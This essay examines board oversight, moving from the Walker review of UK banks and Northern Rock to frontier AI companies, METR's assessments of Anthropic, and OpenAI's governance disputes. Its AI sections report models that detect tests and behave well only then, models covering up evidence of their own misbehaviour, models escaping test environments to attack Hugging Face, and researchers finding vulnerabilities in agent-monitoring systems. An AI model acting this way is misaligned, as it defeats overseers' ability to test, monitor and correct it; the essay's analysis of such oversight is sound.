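In February 2009, the British prime minister asked David Walker, a former Bank of England official and investment banker, to review how the country's banks were governed. Walker (2009), in *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities*, concluded that governance failures had contributed materially to excessive risk-taking. He thought the main problem was how directors behaved, not how boards were organised. In his view, executives should present a proposal and outside directors should test it before the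 board decides, but on many boards this testing had not happened.

Walker gave several reasons. Some directors hesitated to probe complex subjects because they found it hard even to frame a suitable question. Outside directors of large British banks typically spent about 25 days a year on the job. Their boards were also large, with a median of 16 members in 2007/08, compared with an average of 10 at the hundred largest listed companies. On a board of that size, a director who objects can feel isolated, and the others may take silence for agreement.

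The UK's governance code for listed companies, then called the Combined Code, said at least half the board, excluding the chairman, should be independent. Directors would not normally count as independent if they had worked for the company in the previous five years or served on the board for more than nine years. Walker thought these tests kept useful people off bank boards. Retired bankers were unlikely to count as independent at their old bank and were often reluctant to join a competitor, so the industry lost their experience. He wanted directors with financial experience and independence of mind, which he considered "much more relevant than a combination of lesser experience and formal independence".

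Walker didn't think every company needed this. A drug company's board can fix the budget for a research programme in advance, and he argued that the losses from failure fall mainly on shareholders and perhaps large creditors. A bank's exposures can change within days, and its failure can damage the whole economy. The contrast is fair when a drug simply doesn't work, but a drug that injures patients harms people other than investors.

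Walker's advisers told him that existing studies of outside directors offered little guidance, so he relied on interviews and more than 180 written submissions. He also conceded that several of the worst-hit banks had plenty of financial experience on their boards. He thought the other directors may have taken too much comfort from that experience.

### Northern Rock

The British mortgage lender Northern Rock illustrates both the diagnosis and this difficulty. It funded most of its lending by borrowing in financial markets and selling bonds backed by its mortgages, with much less from savers' deposits. In August 2007, investors frightened by losses on American mortgages stopped buying its debt, and Northern Rock could no longer replace its loans as they fell due. In September, news that it needed emergency support from the Bank of England set off a run by depositors, and the government nationalised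 it in February 2008.

Most of Northern Rock's borrowers were still making their payments when the bank got into trouble. A director who asked whether the mortgages were sound would have been told, largely accurately, that they were. It was more important to ask what the bank would do if it couldn't borrow. Its directors were reassured that it raised money in several markets and countries, and they hadn't planned adequately for all of those markets to close at the same time.

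Suppose a bank borrows in four markets, and each has a 5% chance of closing in a given year. If the closures are unrelated, the chance that all four close in the same year is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. But if there is also a 2% chance of a panic that closes every market at once, that chance is at least one in 50. A director could understand each market well and still miss this danger, because it depends on how the markets are connected.

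The House of Commons Treasury Committee, in *The run on the Rock* (2008), blamed Northern Rock's directors for the bank's difficulties and criticised the outside directors for failing to restrain the executives' strategy. The bank's chairman was a science writer with a doctorate in zoology, which fits Walker's complaint about inexperience. But the chairman of its risk committee had previously run NatWest, one of Britain's largest banks. Banking experience evidently wasn't enough to make the board prepare for something that hadn't happened during its members' careers.

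Walker recognised this problem. He distinguished between risks that a bank can measure using its past results and new risks for which the past is a poor guide, such as a whole market becoming illiquid. He thought boards had mostly failed on the new risks.

### Walker's remedies

Walker expected a majority of a bank's outside directors to have relevant financial experience, either from a similar business or from a senior finance or risk job elsewhere. He wanted the rest to come from other fields, so that they could question assumptions the financially experienced directors shared with the executives. He left the independence tests in the Combined Code as they were. Companies could already depart from the Code if they explained why, and he urged banks to use this freedom to appoint former executives and to keep valuable directors beyond nine years. He didn't want a bank to enlarge its board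 just to restore the required proportion of independent directors.

If a bank couldn't find a chairman with both leadership skills and industry experience, Walker put leadership first. A chairman who knew banking but couldn't get directors to speak up would be of little use.

His other main recommendations for the largest listed banks dealt with time and information:

- Several outside directors should commit at least 30 to 36 days a year, and the chairman about two-thirds of his or her working time.
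- The board should have a risk committee separate from its audit committee, to advise on the bank's current exposures and on how much risk it should take in future.
- A chief risk officer, independent of the business units, should report to this committee as well as to the chief executive or finance chief, and management should not be able to remove the officer without the board's agreement.
- Outside directors should get regular training and dedicated staff support.
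- The regulator should have experienced former bankers help to interview proposed directors.

Audit committees mostly review the past, checking whether the accounts are right and staff have followed the rules. Walker thought they were too busy to look ahead as well. He also wanted the risk committee to consider outside advice, and to have someone examine the risks of any big acquisition before the board voted on it.

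Having a chief risk officer may be the most useful of these ideas, because the officer gives directors a source of firm-specific knowledge that doesn't depend entirely on the chief executive's goodwill. Directors would gain much less from spending an extra week reading papers written by management.

Some respondents thought that a fixed minimum number of days would exclude serving chief executives and directors from abroad, so Walker applied it only to "several" directors. He rejected having a full-time outside director because he feared that one would get in the executives' way. He also rejected two-tier boards, because supervisory boards didn't seem to get better or quicker information than outsiders on a unitary board, and he saw no reason to think that two-tier boards had performed better at banks in Germany, Switzerland and the Benelux countries.

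### Did more independent boards do worse?

Erkens and colleagues measured how much each firm's shareholders gained or lost between January 2007 and September 2008. They compared firms within the same country and industry and adjusted for size, debt and the previous year's share returns. They counted every director who wasn't a full-time employee as independent, so their results are about outside directors in general.

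During the crisis, shareholder returns were about four percentage points lower at firms with ten percentage points more outside directors. Shareholders in the average firm lost 29%. Greater risk-taking doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Erkens and colleagues found no reliable link between the share of outside directors and either the chance of default or the volatility of the share price before the crisis.

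They did find that firms with more outsiders on their boards raised more money by selling new shares during the crisis. Of the 296 firms, 57 sold new shares, raising 2% of their assets on average. New capital makes a bank safer, but it can be expensive for existing shareholders.

Suppose a bank owes its lenders £100 million, and its assets are equally likely to end up worth £120 million or £80 million. Shareholders will get £20 million or nothing, so their stake is worth £10 million. Lenders will get £100 million or £80 million, so their claim is worth £90 million. The bank now sells £10 million of new shares and keeps the cash.

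| Value in £ million | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 90 | 95 |
| Existing shareholders | 10 | 5 |
| New shareholders | – | 10 |

The new investors get shares worth the £10 million they paid. The existing shareholders lose £5 million, and the lenders gain it because the cash will cover part of any shortfall. If the government would have covered the lenders' losses, taxpayers gain the £5 million instead.

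Around the announcement of a share sale, the firm's shares fell by about 2.3% relative to the world market, and the yearly cost of insuring its debt against default fell by about 0.04% of the amount insured. Firms that raised more capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis, though the statistical evidence was weak. When Erkens and colleagues left out the 57 firms, the link between outside directors and poor returns was no longer statistically significant.

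So the result makes outside directors look bad when judged by shareholder value but rather good when judged by risk to everyone else. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the firms in the worst trouble also had the greatest need of capital, and excluding them removes many of the largest losses from the comparison. But the link between outside directors and capital raising remained after Erkens and colleagues controlled for how much each firm had written off. Their main result also held when they controlled for the board's financial expertise and whether it had a risk committee.

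Beltratti and Stulz studied large banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Their sample was 164 banks in 31 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets, according to slides by Stulz (2012). They scored each board on how closely it followed accepted ideas of good governance for shareholders, including independence. In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), they report that banks with higher scores performed significantly worse, had been no less risky before the crisis and cut their lending more during it. Banks with more capital did better, as did banks with more deposits, which Northern Rock had been short of.

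Adams (2012) compared financial and other firms between 1996 and 2007 and found that banks which received American bailout money had more independent boards than other banks. Bigger banks may have had both more independent boards and a better chance of a rescue, and a careful board might accept public capital that a bolder one would refuse, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that the bailed-out banks had worse directors. Adams also found that governance at financial firms was, on average, not obviously worse than at other firms.

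Having an independent board in 2006 did little to protect a bank from the crisis, and this part of Walker's argument has held up best. But none of this evidence shows that independence caused the losses.

### Whom were the directors serving?

Walker's remedy assumes that directors who understood the risks would have limited them, but a director who understands a risk may decide it is good for shareholders. A bank that earns £1 a year on every £100 of assets, after paying its lenders, makes a 10% return if shareholders have put in £10, and a 25% return if they have put in only £4. With the smaller stake, a 4% fall in asset values wipes out the shareholders, and any further loss falls on lenders or taxpayers. Shareholders could reasonably want their directors to choose the smaller stake.

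Walker accepted that investors had gone along with banks' rising debt, and wrote that this was "not necessarily irrational" when they would get all of the gains and bear only part of a catastrophic loss. But he rejected proposals to give directors a wider duty to depositors or taxpayers, or to add a director to represent the public interest, because he thought more duties would distract boards. He relied on regulators to limit the debt, and warned that governance alone couldn't stop banks and their shareholders from taking such risks if public policy allowed it.

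Beltratti and Stulz found some evidence that shareholders had wanted the risks. In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (2012), they report that the banks with the best share returns in 2006 suffered the largest losses in the crisis. The market had apparently rewarded the strategies that later failed. Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues studied legal provisions that protect a bank's managers from shareholder pressure, and found that banks whose managers were better protected in 2003 were less likely to need a bailout in 2008 or 2009. If the problem had been reckless managers whom shareholders couldn't control, those banks should have been more likely to need one.

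Minton, Taillard and Williamson report the most awkward finding for Walker, that banks with more financial experts on their boards carried more risk and more debt in the run-up to the crisis. These banks' shares did better before the crisis and worse once it began. They also found that banks with more independent directors carried less risk, at least on measures based on market prices. Large banks accounted for most of these patterns.

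American banks that planned to take more risk may have recruited more experts, so the experts may not have caused the risk-taking. In Europe, by contrast, banks whose directors had more banking experience were less likely to take part in a bailout. Still, the American pattern is what we would expect if experts used their knowledge to find profitable risks and approved them. Non-financial firms with industry experts on their boards also tended to have higher value and pursue bolder research, and their owners bore most of the cost of failure.

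There is less support for the idea that independent directors in particular pushed banks into danger. Neither Erkens and colleagues nor Minton and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors took more risk before the crisis. Boards that issued shares at the bottom of the market did so at their existing shareholders' expense, so they weren't acting only in those shareholders' interests. They may have feared for their reputations if the bank collapsed, or regulators may have pressed them to issue the shares. There is stronger evidence that pressure from shareholders encouraged risk-taking. In Erkens and colleagues' sample, firms in which institutions such as pension and mutual funds held more of the shares took more risk before the crisis.

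### When independence is bad for lenders

Bradley and Chen (*Does Board Independence Reduce the Cost of Debt?*, 2014) tested more directly whether independent directors favour shareholders over others with money at stake. They used the American rule changes of 2002 and 2003 and a sample of large, mid-sized and small listed companies, most of them not banks.

A firm's lenders gain when directors stop managers from wasting money or hiding losses, but they lose when directors approve a gamble, because lenders get only the agreed interest and any further profit goes to shareholders. This conflict between lenders and shareholders is worse when the firm is close to failure, since shareholders then have little left to lose.

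Bradley and Chen measured this through the bond spread, the extra yearly return investors demand for holding a company's bond instead of a government one. They followed spreads from 2001 to 2005 and compared firms the rules forced to change with firms that already complied. On average, independence made no detectable difference. But at firms with below-median credit ratings, replacing one non-independent director with an independent one raised the spread by about 19%, or 0.6 percentage points. At firms with better ratings, it lowered the spread by about 17%.

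Bradley and Chen also found that the firms' share prices became more volatile, relative to those of firms that already complied, and that the firms held less cash, leaving less of a cushion in a bad year. They put the increase in volatility at 0.64% for each additional independent director, but they seem to have treated a change in a logarithm as a change in the level. If so, their estimate implies an increase of about 2.4%. Either way, the effect is small. Research spending didn't rise measurably, and debt rose measurably in only one version of the test.

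The study has some of the weaknesses that Atanasov and Black found in other work on these reforms, though Bradley and Chen gave more weight to compliant firms that resembled the non-compliant ones. The main results on debt depend on 71 non-compliant firms. To count as non-compliant, a firm also had to make its board more independent after 2002, so firms' own choices again affect the comparison. Bradley and Chen acknowledge that an earlier study of the same rules, by Bargeron and co-authors, linked independence to less risk-taking.

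The result is also hard to apply to banks. Before the crisis, liabilities averaged 90% of assets at the firms Erkens and colleagues studied, which by Bradley and Chen's reasoning should make independent directors dangerous to lenders. But most large banks also had good credit ratings, which should make independent directors helpful to lenders. Insured depositors also have little reason to demand more interest from a risky bank, so the spread on its debt may not rise enough for anyone to notice the risk.

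A director can be independent of management but not of shareholders, whose interests the director usually has a duty to promote. A board can therefore do what governance reformers ask and still increase the risk to people outside the firm.

### What the rules kept

European legislators adopted much of Walker's programme. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, bank directors must have enough knowledge, skill, experience and time for the job. Directors of significant banks may generally hold no more than four non-executive directorships, or two alongside one executive post. These banks must also have a risk committee of non-executive directors who can understand the bank's risk strategy. Management can't remove the head of risk without the approval of the board in its supervisory role.

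The directive requires "independence of mind" from every director, a phrase close to Walker's own. But under later guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which sets common standards for EU supervisors, the chair and most members of the risk committee at the most important banks should still be formally independent.

Britain kept similar rules for its large banks after leaving the EU. Since 2016, the chairs of a bank's board and main committees have also had personal responsibilities, and regulators can penalise them for failing to meet these. The UK's general governance code barely reflects Walker's more relaxed attitude to the independence tests. The version in force since January 2025 keeps both the five-year and the nine-year test, although companies can still make an exception if they explain it.

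As of 2026, the UK and the EU want bank directors to be both knowledgeable and independent, whereas Walker described a choice between the two. A revision of the EU directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, also strengthens supervisors' checks on whether directors are suitable.

Banks changed their committees quickly, but experience on their boards has been harder to change. Board Agenda's *New world order for global banking* (2018) reports that all the American and European banks that regulators consider most important to the global system had set up specialist risk committees. A decade earlier, only JP Morgan had a separate one. *Boards of banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) studied banks in 90 countries between 2000 and 2020 and found that their directors were highly independent but had limited banking experience. Levels of independence converged across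 countries, while American banks had less experienced directors than banks elsewhere.

A bank's country explained most of the differences in board independence but very little of the differences in experience. Rule-makers can easily count directors without ties to management, but they have to judge whether a career in insurance or accounting prepares someone to question a bank's funding. In an earlier version of the paper, Ferreira, Kirchmaier and Metzger (2011) found that boards gained experience as their banks grew and when performance worsened. This suggests that banks look for knowledgeable directors when they think they need them, which may be too late.

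### Has the change made banks safer?

Nobody appears to have shown that putting more weight on experience made banks safer. IESE Business School's *Will financial reforms really help prevent another financial crisis?* (2018), which describes Duro and Ormazábal's review of the evidence, reported that the effects of the governance reforms were still debated ten years after the crisis. The reforms are hard to test because regulators made banks hold more capital and cash at around the same time. And once every large bank has a risk committee, there are no similar banks without one for comparison.

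The better evidence since the crisis is about independence. In *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change …?*, Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey followed large banks in several countries from 2004 to 2014. Increases in board independence led to more prudent risk-taking after 2009 than before, partly because independent boards favoured holding more capital. If that is right, independent directors became more careful once regulators and the public expected boards to protect creditors and taxpayers as well as shareholders. Another possible explanation is that regulators pushed hardest on the banks whose boards were changing most.

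Under the American bailout, the Treasury could appoint independent directors to the board of a rescued bank that had missed six dividend payments to it. *The carrot and the stick*, a study of the programme, found that an unusual number of banks missed exactly five payments and then stopped missing them. Managers evidently didn't want these directors. Where the Treasury did appoint them, the banks performed better, paid their chief executives less and rose in value. The study concludes that the threat of appointments made rescued banks less tempted to behave badly at the government's expense.

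Those directors were independent of management in the usual sense, but they owed their seats to a body that stood to lose if the bank failed. Walker concentrated on what directors know and how much time they give to the job. He left the power to appoint them with shareholders, who had mostly been content with the risks banks were taking before the crisis.

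## Why is frontier AI research so costly for outside directors to understand?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their outside directors face most of the obstacles that directors of drug companies and banks do. They also face at least one that is largely new, which is that the people who build a model often can't explain its behaviour. Even a completely candid chief executive therefore couldn't fully inform the board. But in the best-known dispute over what an AI company's directors knew, which concerned OpenAI before November 2023, anybody could have understood most of the facts that directors say they lacked.

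### What one answer cost METR

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, tried to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The answer matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find and fix one model's dangers before the next arrives.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. An outside director who gave the company 36 days a year, the upper figure in Walker's recommendation for large banks, would need almost four years to put in the same time, roughly 137 working days.

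Even then, the answer was uncertain. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, and other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A director who saw only one of these numbers couldn't tell how much it depended on the method.

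A director would probably need less than the 137 days, since a board can read METR's conclusions without repeating its work. But that time covered only one question, at a company that cooperated. The figure is also a more direct guide to how hard a firm is for outsiders to understand than the analysts' forecasts that researchers use for other firms.

### Results kept secret from competitors

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.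 Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The company's reason is believable because a rival could copy a training method without anyone outside noticing. A drug company, by contrast, can patent a molecule and sue anyone who sells it.

This secrecy needn't leave directors uninformed, because a company can show its board what it hides from the public. But it does deprive them of help from investors and other outsiders, who see little of the evidence. Ellen Aprill, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), says it is hard even to know how well an AI company is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little. A director also can't ask a friend at another laboratory whether a puzzling result looks right. Directors with recent industry experience could make the most sense of the results, but their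 contacts would also worry the company most.

### Models that their developers can't fully explain

Engineers train a model by adjusting a huge set of numbers until its outputs improve, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. A partial substitute is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes out on the way to an answer.

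In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. All three had worked on safety at the company, which had dismissed them the week before. Korbak had helped investigate why the chains of thought of one recent class of models had become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's researchers had noticed the change and then had to look for its cause.

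When management doesn't know the answer either, a friendlier board wouldn't learn any more, because management has no answer to share. Gregor and Michaeli's model, in which a sceptical board gets the chief executive to order better tests, fits this case better than the friendly-board model.

But a model, unlike a drug, can behave differently when it is being tested, which can make the results misleading. Balesni was among the first researchers to notice that models could distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks, but detects 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. The tests will then show a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true one, and running more of the same tests would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

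### Tests that staff run on their own work

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. As Stokel-Walker explains, the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Directors who want to question that decision start from an assessment by people who work for the chief executive.

Anthropic's risk reports show how much can depend on interpreting the evidence. Its February 2026 report assessed the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including the company's own tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey results were little evidence about overall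 risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions, and because earlier METR research had found it hard to get accurate answers from such surveys. A director would need access to the survey and some training in research methods to see these weaknesses.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's next report, written in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate slightly under two. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was, if anything, too high, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

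Neither version was false, but a reader of the public one would have been more confident that the company was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. A board that asked only whether the risk was low would have got a correct answer without learning that the threshold may have been crossed.

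Outside directors can face these difficulties even when staff are not deceiving them. When Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. The weakness in the February report was its reasoning, and a part-time director would find weak reasoning harder to spot than a missing document.

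### What small teams know

Engineers and researchers several levels below the board are often the first to see a danger. A September 2026 New York Times article, which also ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

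The newspaper saw the messages, so the warnings are well documented. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from employees who spoke anonymously, and the emails can't show whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack. According to a Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman said in reply that the company takes every safety report seriously and has special channels for them. He also accepted that it needed to improve its safety work faster.

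The same summary reports that, according to staff, OpenAI's president and its head of information security made most day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, wasn't deeply involved. If so, a director who asked Altman about security might have got an honest answer that left out what the two employees knew. The director would also have had no reason to ask unless an executive had passed on the warnings.

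When only a few employees know something, a company can lose that knowledge if they leave. Before OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak was its technical contact with METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else and that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They were defending their own conduct, so their account is one side of a dispute. But the fear they describe would make it harder for a director to get information even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them.

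Until 2024, OpenAI's departing employees could lose their shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed.

### Change between board meetings

A board that meets eight times a year has about six and a half weeks between meetings. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's models now improve as much in that time as they used to in 13 weeks. Across METR's range, the figure would be about 8 to 20 weeks.

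Directors' knowledge then goes out of date faster. The director in the earlier illustration could never know more than half of what mattered. If her knowledge became obsolete twice as fast, that limit would fall to a third. This is only a rough guide, because models' test scores can improve twice as fast without making everything a director knows obsolete twice as fast.

Specialists have struggled to keep up too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team hadn't expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially. Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. METR's and Anthropic's figures are compatible, but a director who read only one would have had a different picture from a director who read only the other.

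### Models in use before release

A company can use a model for its own research for some time before customers get it. In a January 2025 note, METR argued that models can be dangerous before public release, so testing them just before launch doesn't adequately manage the risk. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during testing, so a board that examined each model only when management proposed to release it would have been too late.

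Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Directors who follow the company through its product launches are therefore seeing its older models, and they may not know there are newer ones to ask about.

### What OpenAI's board was not told

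On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI's business dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

One of them, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gave her account the following May. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports her claim that Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company.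 She said he had also given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it nearly impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. She found out by asking for the documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

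Other former directors supported parts of this account in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports Tasha McCauley's testimony that the board had little confidence in the information it received. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports Shivon Zilis's testimony that directors had expressed "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Daily Journal quotes Toner's own testimony that she was used to the board not being informed about things.

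Altman defended his honesty under oath, according to Reuters' *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* (2026). The jury didn't rule on the merits of Musk's claims because it found that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). Altman has a partial defence on ChatGPT, since OpenAI reportedly expected little from the launch, and developers had been able to use the underlying model for months.

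Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's new board, gave the company's main reply to Toner. He was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and he cited an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. They found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board had acted within its powers but in haste and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

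These findings contradict Toner less directly than Taylor's reply implies. They concern why the directors acted, and she also says they acted because they could no longer believe Altman. The lawyers concluded that the board's public statement of November 2023 accurately gave its reasons. But the summary doesn't address her individual examples, and OpenAI didn't publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) notes. The outside evidence is therefore stronger for a collapse of trust than for any particular charge of lying.

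If the directors' account is broadly right, their ignorance had little to do with the nature of the research. A product launch, a stake in a fund and a committee's approval are simple facts that a retired airline executive could understand as well as a computer scientist. The approval was also easy to check once Toner asked for the documents. Such a board is hard to inform because its members have to verify even simple statements and must guess which ones need checking.

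The episode fits the friendly-board model's prediction that a chief executive will tell a board less if it might overrule him. But it is equally possible that this executive would have been just as guarded with a friendly board, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Drug companies and banks

Most of these costs exist elsewhere in some form.

| Source of cost | Frontier AI company | Drug company | Bank |
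|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Rivals could quickly copy a method | Patents protect many discoveries | Positions are secret, but accounts follow common rules |
| Unexplained behaviour | A model may behave differently under test | A drug may have unexpected side effects | Markets may behave in new ways |
| Who checks the staff's work | Largely evaluators whom the company lets in | A regulator, before the drug goes on sale | Auditors and bank supervisors |
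| Informal knowledge | Held by small research teams | Held by trial staff, with required records | Held by traders and risk staff |
| Speed of change | Weeks or months | Often years for a trial | Days for some exposures |
| Harm before a product launch | Possible in tests and internal use | Possible for patients in trials | Usually less relevant |

A bank's situation can change faster than an AI laboratory's. Northern Rock's funding disappeared within weeks, while even a fast-moving laboratory usually takes longer to train a new model. Doctors also prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work. They can do so fairly safely because trials compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

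The larger difference is that an AI company's directors can't assume that somebody with a right to the evidence has already checked it. A drug company's directors know that a regulator will examine the trial data before anyone can sell the drug, and a bank's directors know that supervisors can demand its records. METR, by contrast, studied Anthropic's research because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic controlled which details METR could publish. Without an assured outside check, the board's ignorance is more harmful to people outside the firm, even where the facts are no harder to learn than a bank's.

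### What has become cheaper to learn

A director can get some facts about AI models more easily than comparable facts about other firms' products. Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the tests it has been through. A director can read one in an evening, and outside researchers often criticise it within days. Anthropic's estimate that its research was going at least 1.5 times as fast appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company writes these documents itself and normally publishes them only when it releases a model.

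Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap. In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. Apart from exceptions that the report identifies, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Not all of METR's work has therefore involved redactions as heavy as those in November, perhaps because rivals would gain more from research methods than from evidence about how models misbehave.

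The amount of work required also depends on the question. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI. Each person spent about 15 working days, roughly a ninth of the time METR needed to estimate the pace of Anthropic's research. Showing that a safeguard fails takes much less work than measuring a trend, and a director needs little expertise to understand that someone got past it. A test that finds no vulnerabilities is less informative, because it may just have been too short.

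AI tools could further reduce the effort directors need to understand frontier research. METR used free access to Anthropic's models mainly to analyse data. A director could similarly use a model to compare a 200-page safety report with the underlying test results and list any discrepancies. That might save weeks of reading, but only if she had the test results as well as the report.

She would also have to choose which model to trust. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, which is a reason not to rely solely on the company's model to check itself. A competitor's model would be more independent, but using it could send the company's secrets to the competitor.

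## How have AI companies combined independence and knowledge on their boards?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outsiders unusual power over their boards, but they differ in who provides the technical knowledge. Two AI researchers sit on OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. At Anthropic, the directors who know most about the research are executives, while a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses a majority of the board. OpenAI's committee has the clearer right to stop a model's release. Neither company has published enough to show how much its outsiders learn about the research.

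### Who controls OpenAI's board

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to Stokel-Walker, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company. The Foundation has far more power than that stake would normally give it, because OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for their not opposing the restructuring. Under its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

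These rights come with a special class of shares, which the Foundation could choose to give up. It must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change that would materially reduce these rights. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, but the notice would leave some time to go to court.

The company's directors also have an unusual duty to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In the earlier example of a profitable project that might cause a $20 billion accident, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore shareholders' expected gain. Walker rejected a wider duty of this kind for bank directors.

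When the duty applies depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Managers who bring a launch forward by two weeks to beat a rival may see this as a commercial decision, even though it leaves less time for testing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell when the duty applies.

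Critics also doubt that the Foundation is independent of the company. Nearly all its directors sit on the company's board too, and Bret Taylor chairs both. If the Foundation voted on whether to remove the company's directors, most of the voters would be deciding on their own removal. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

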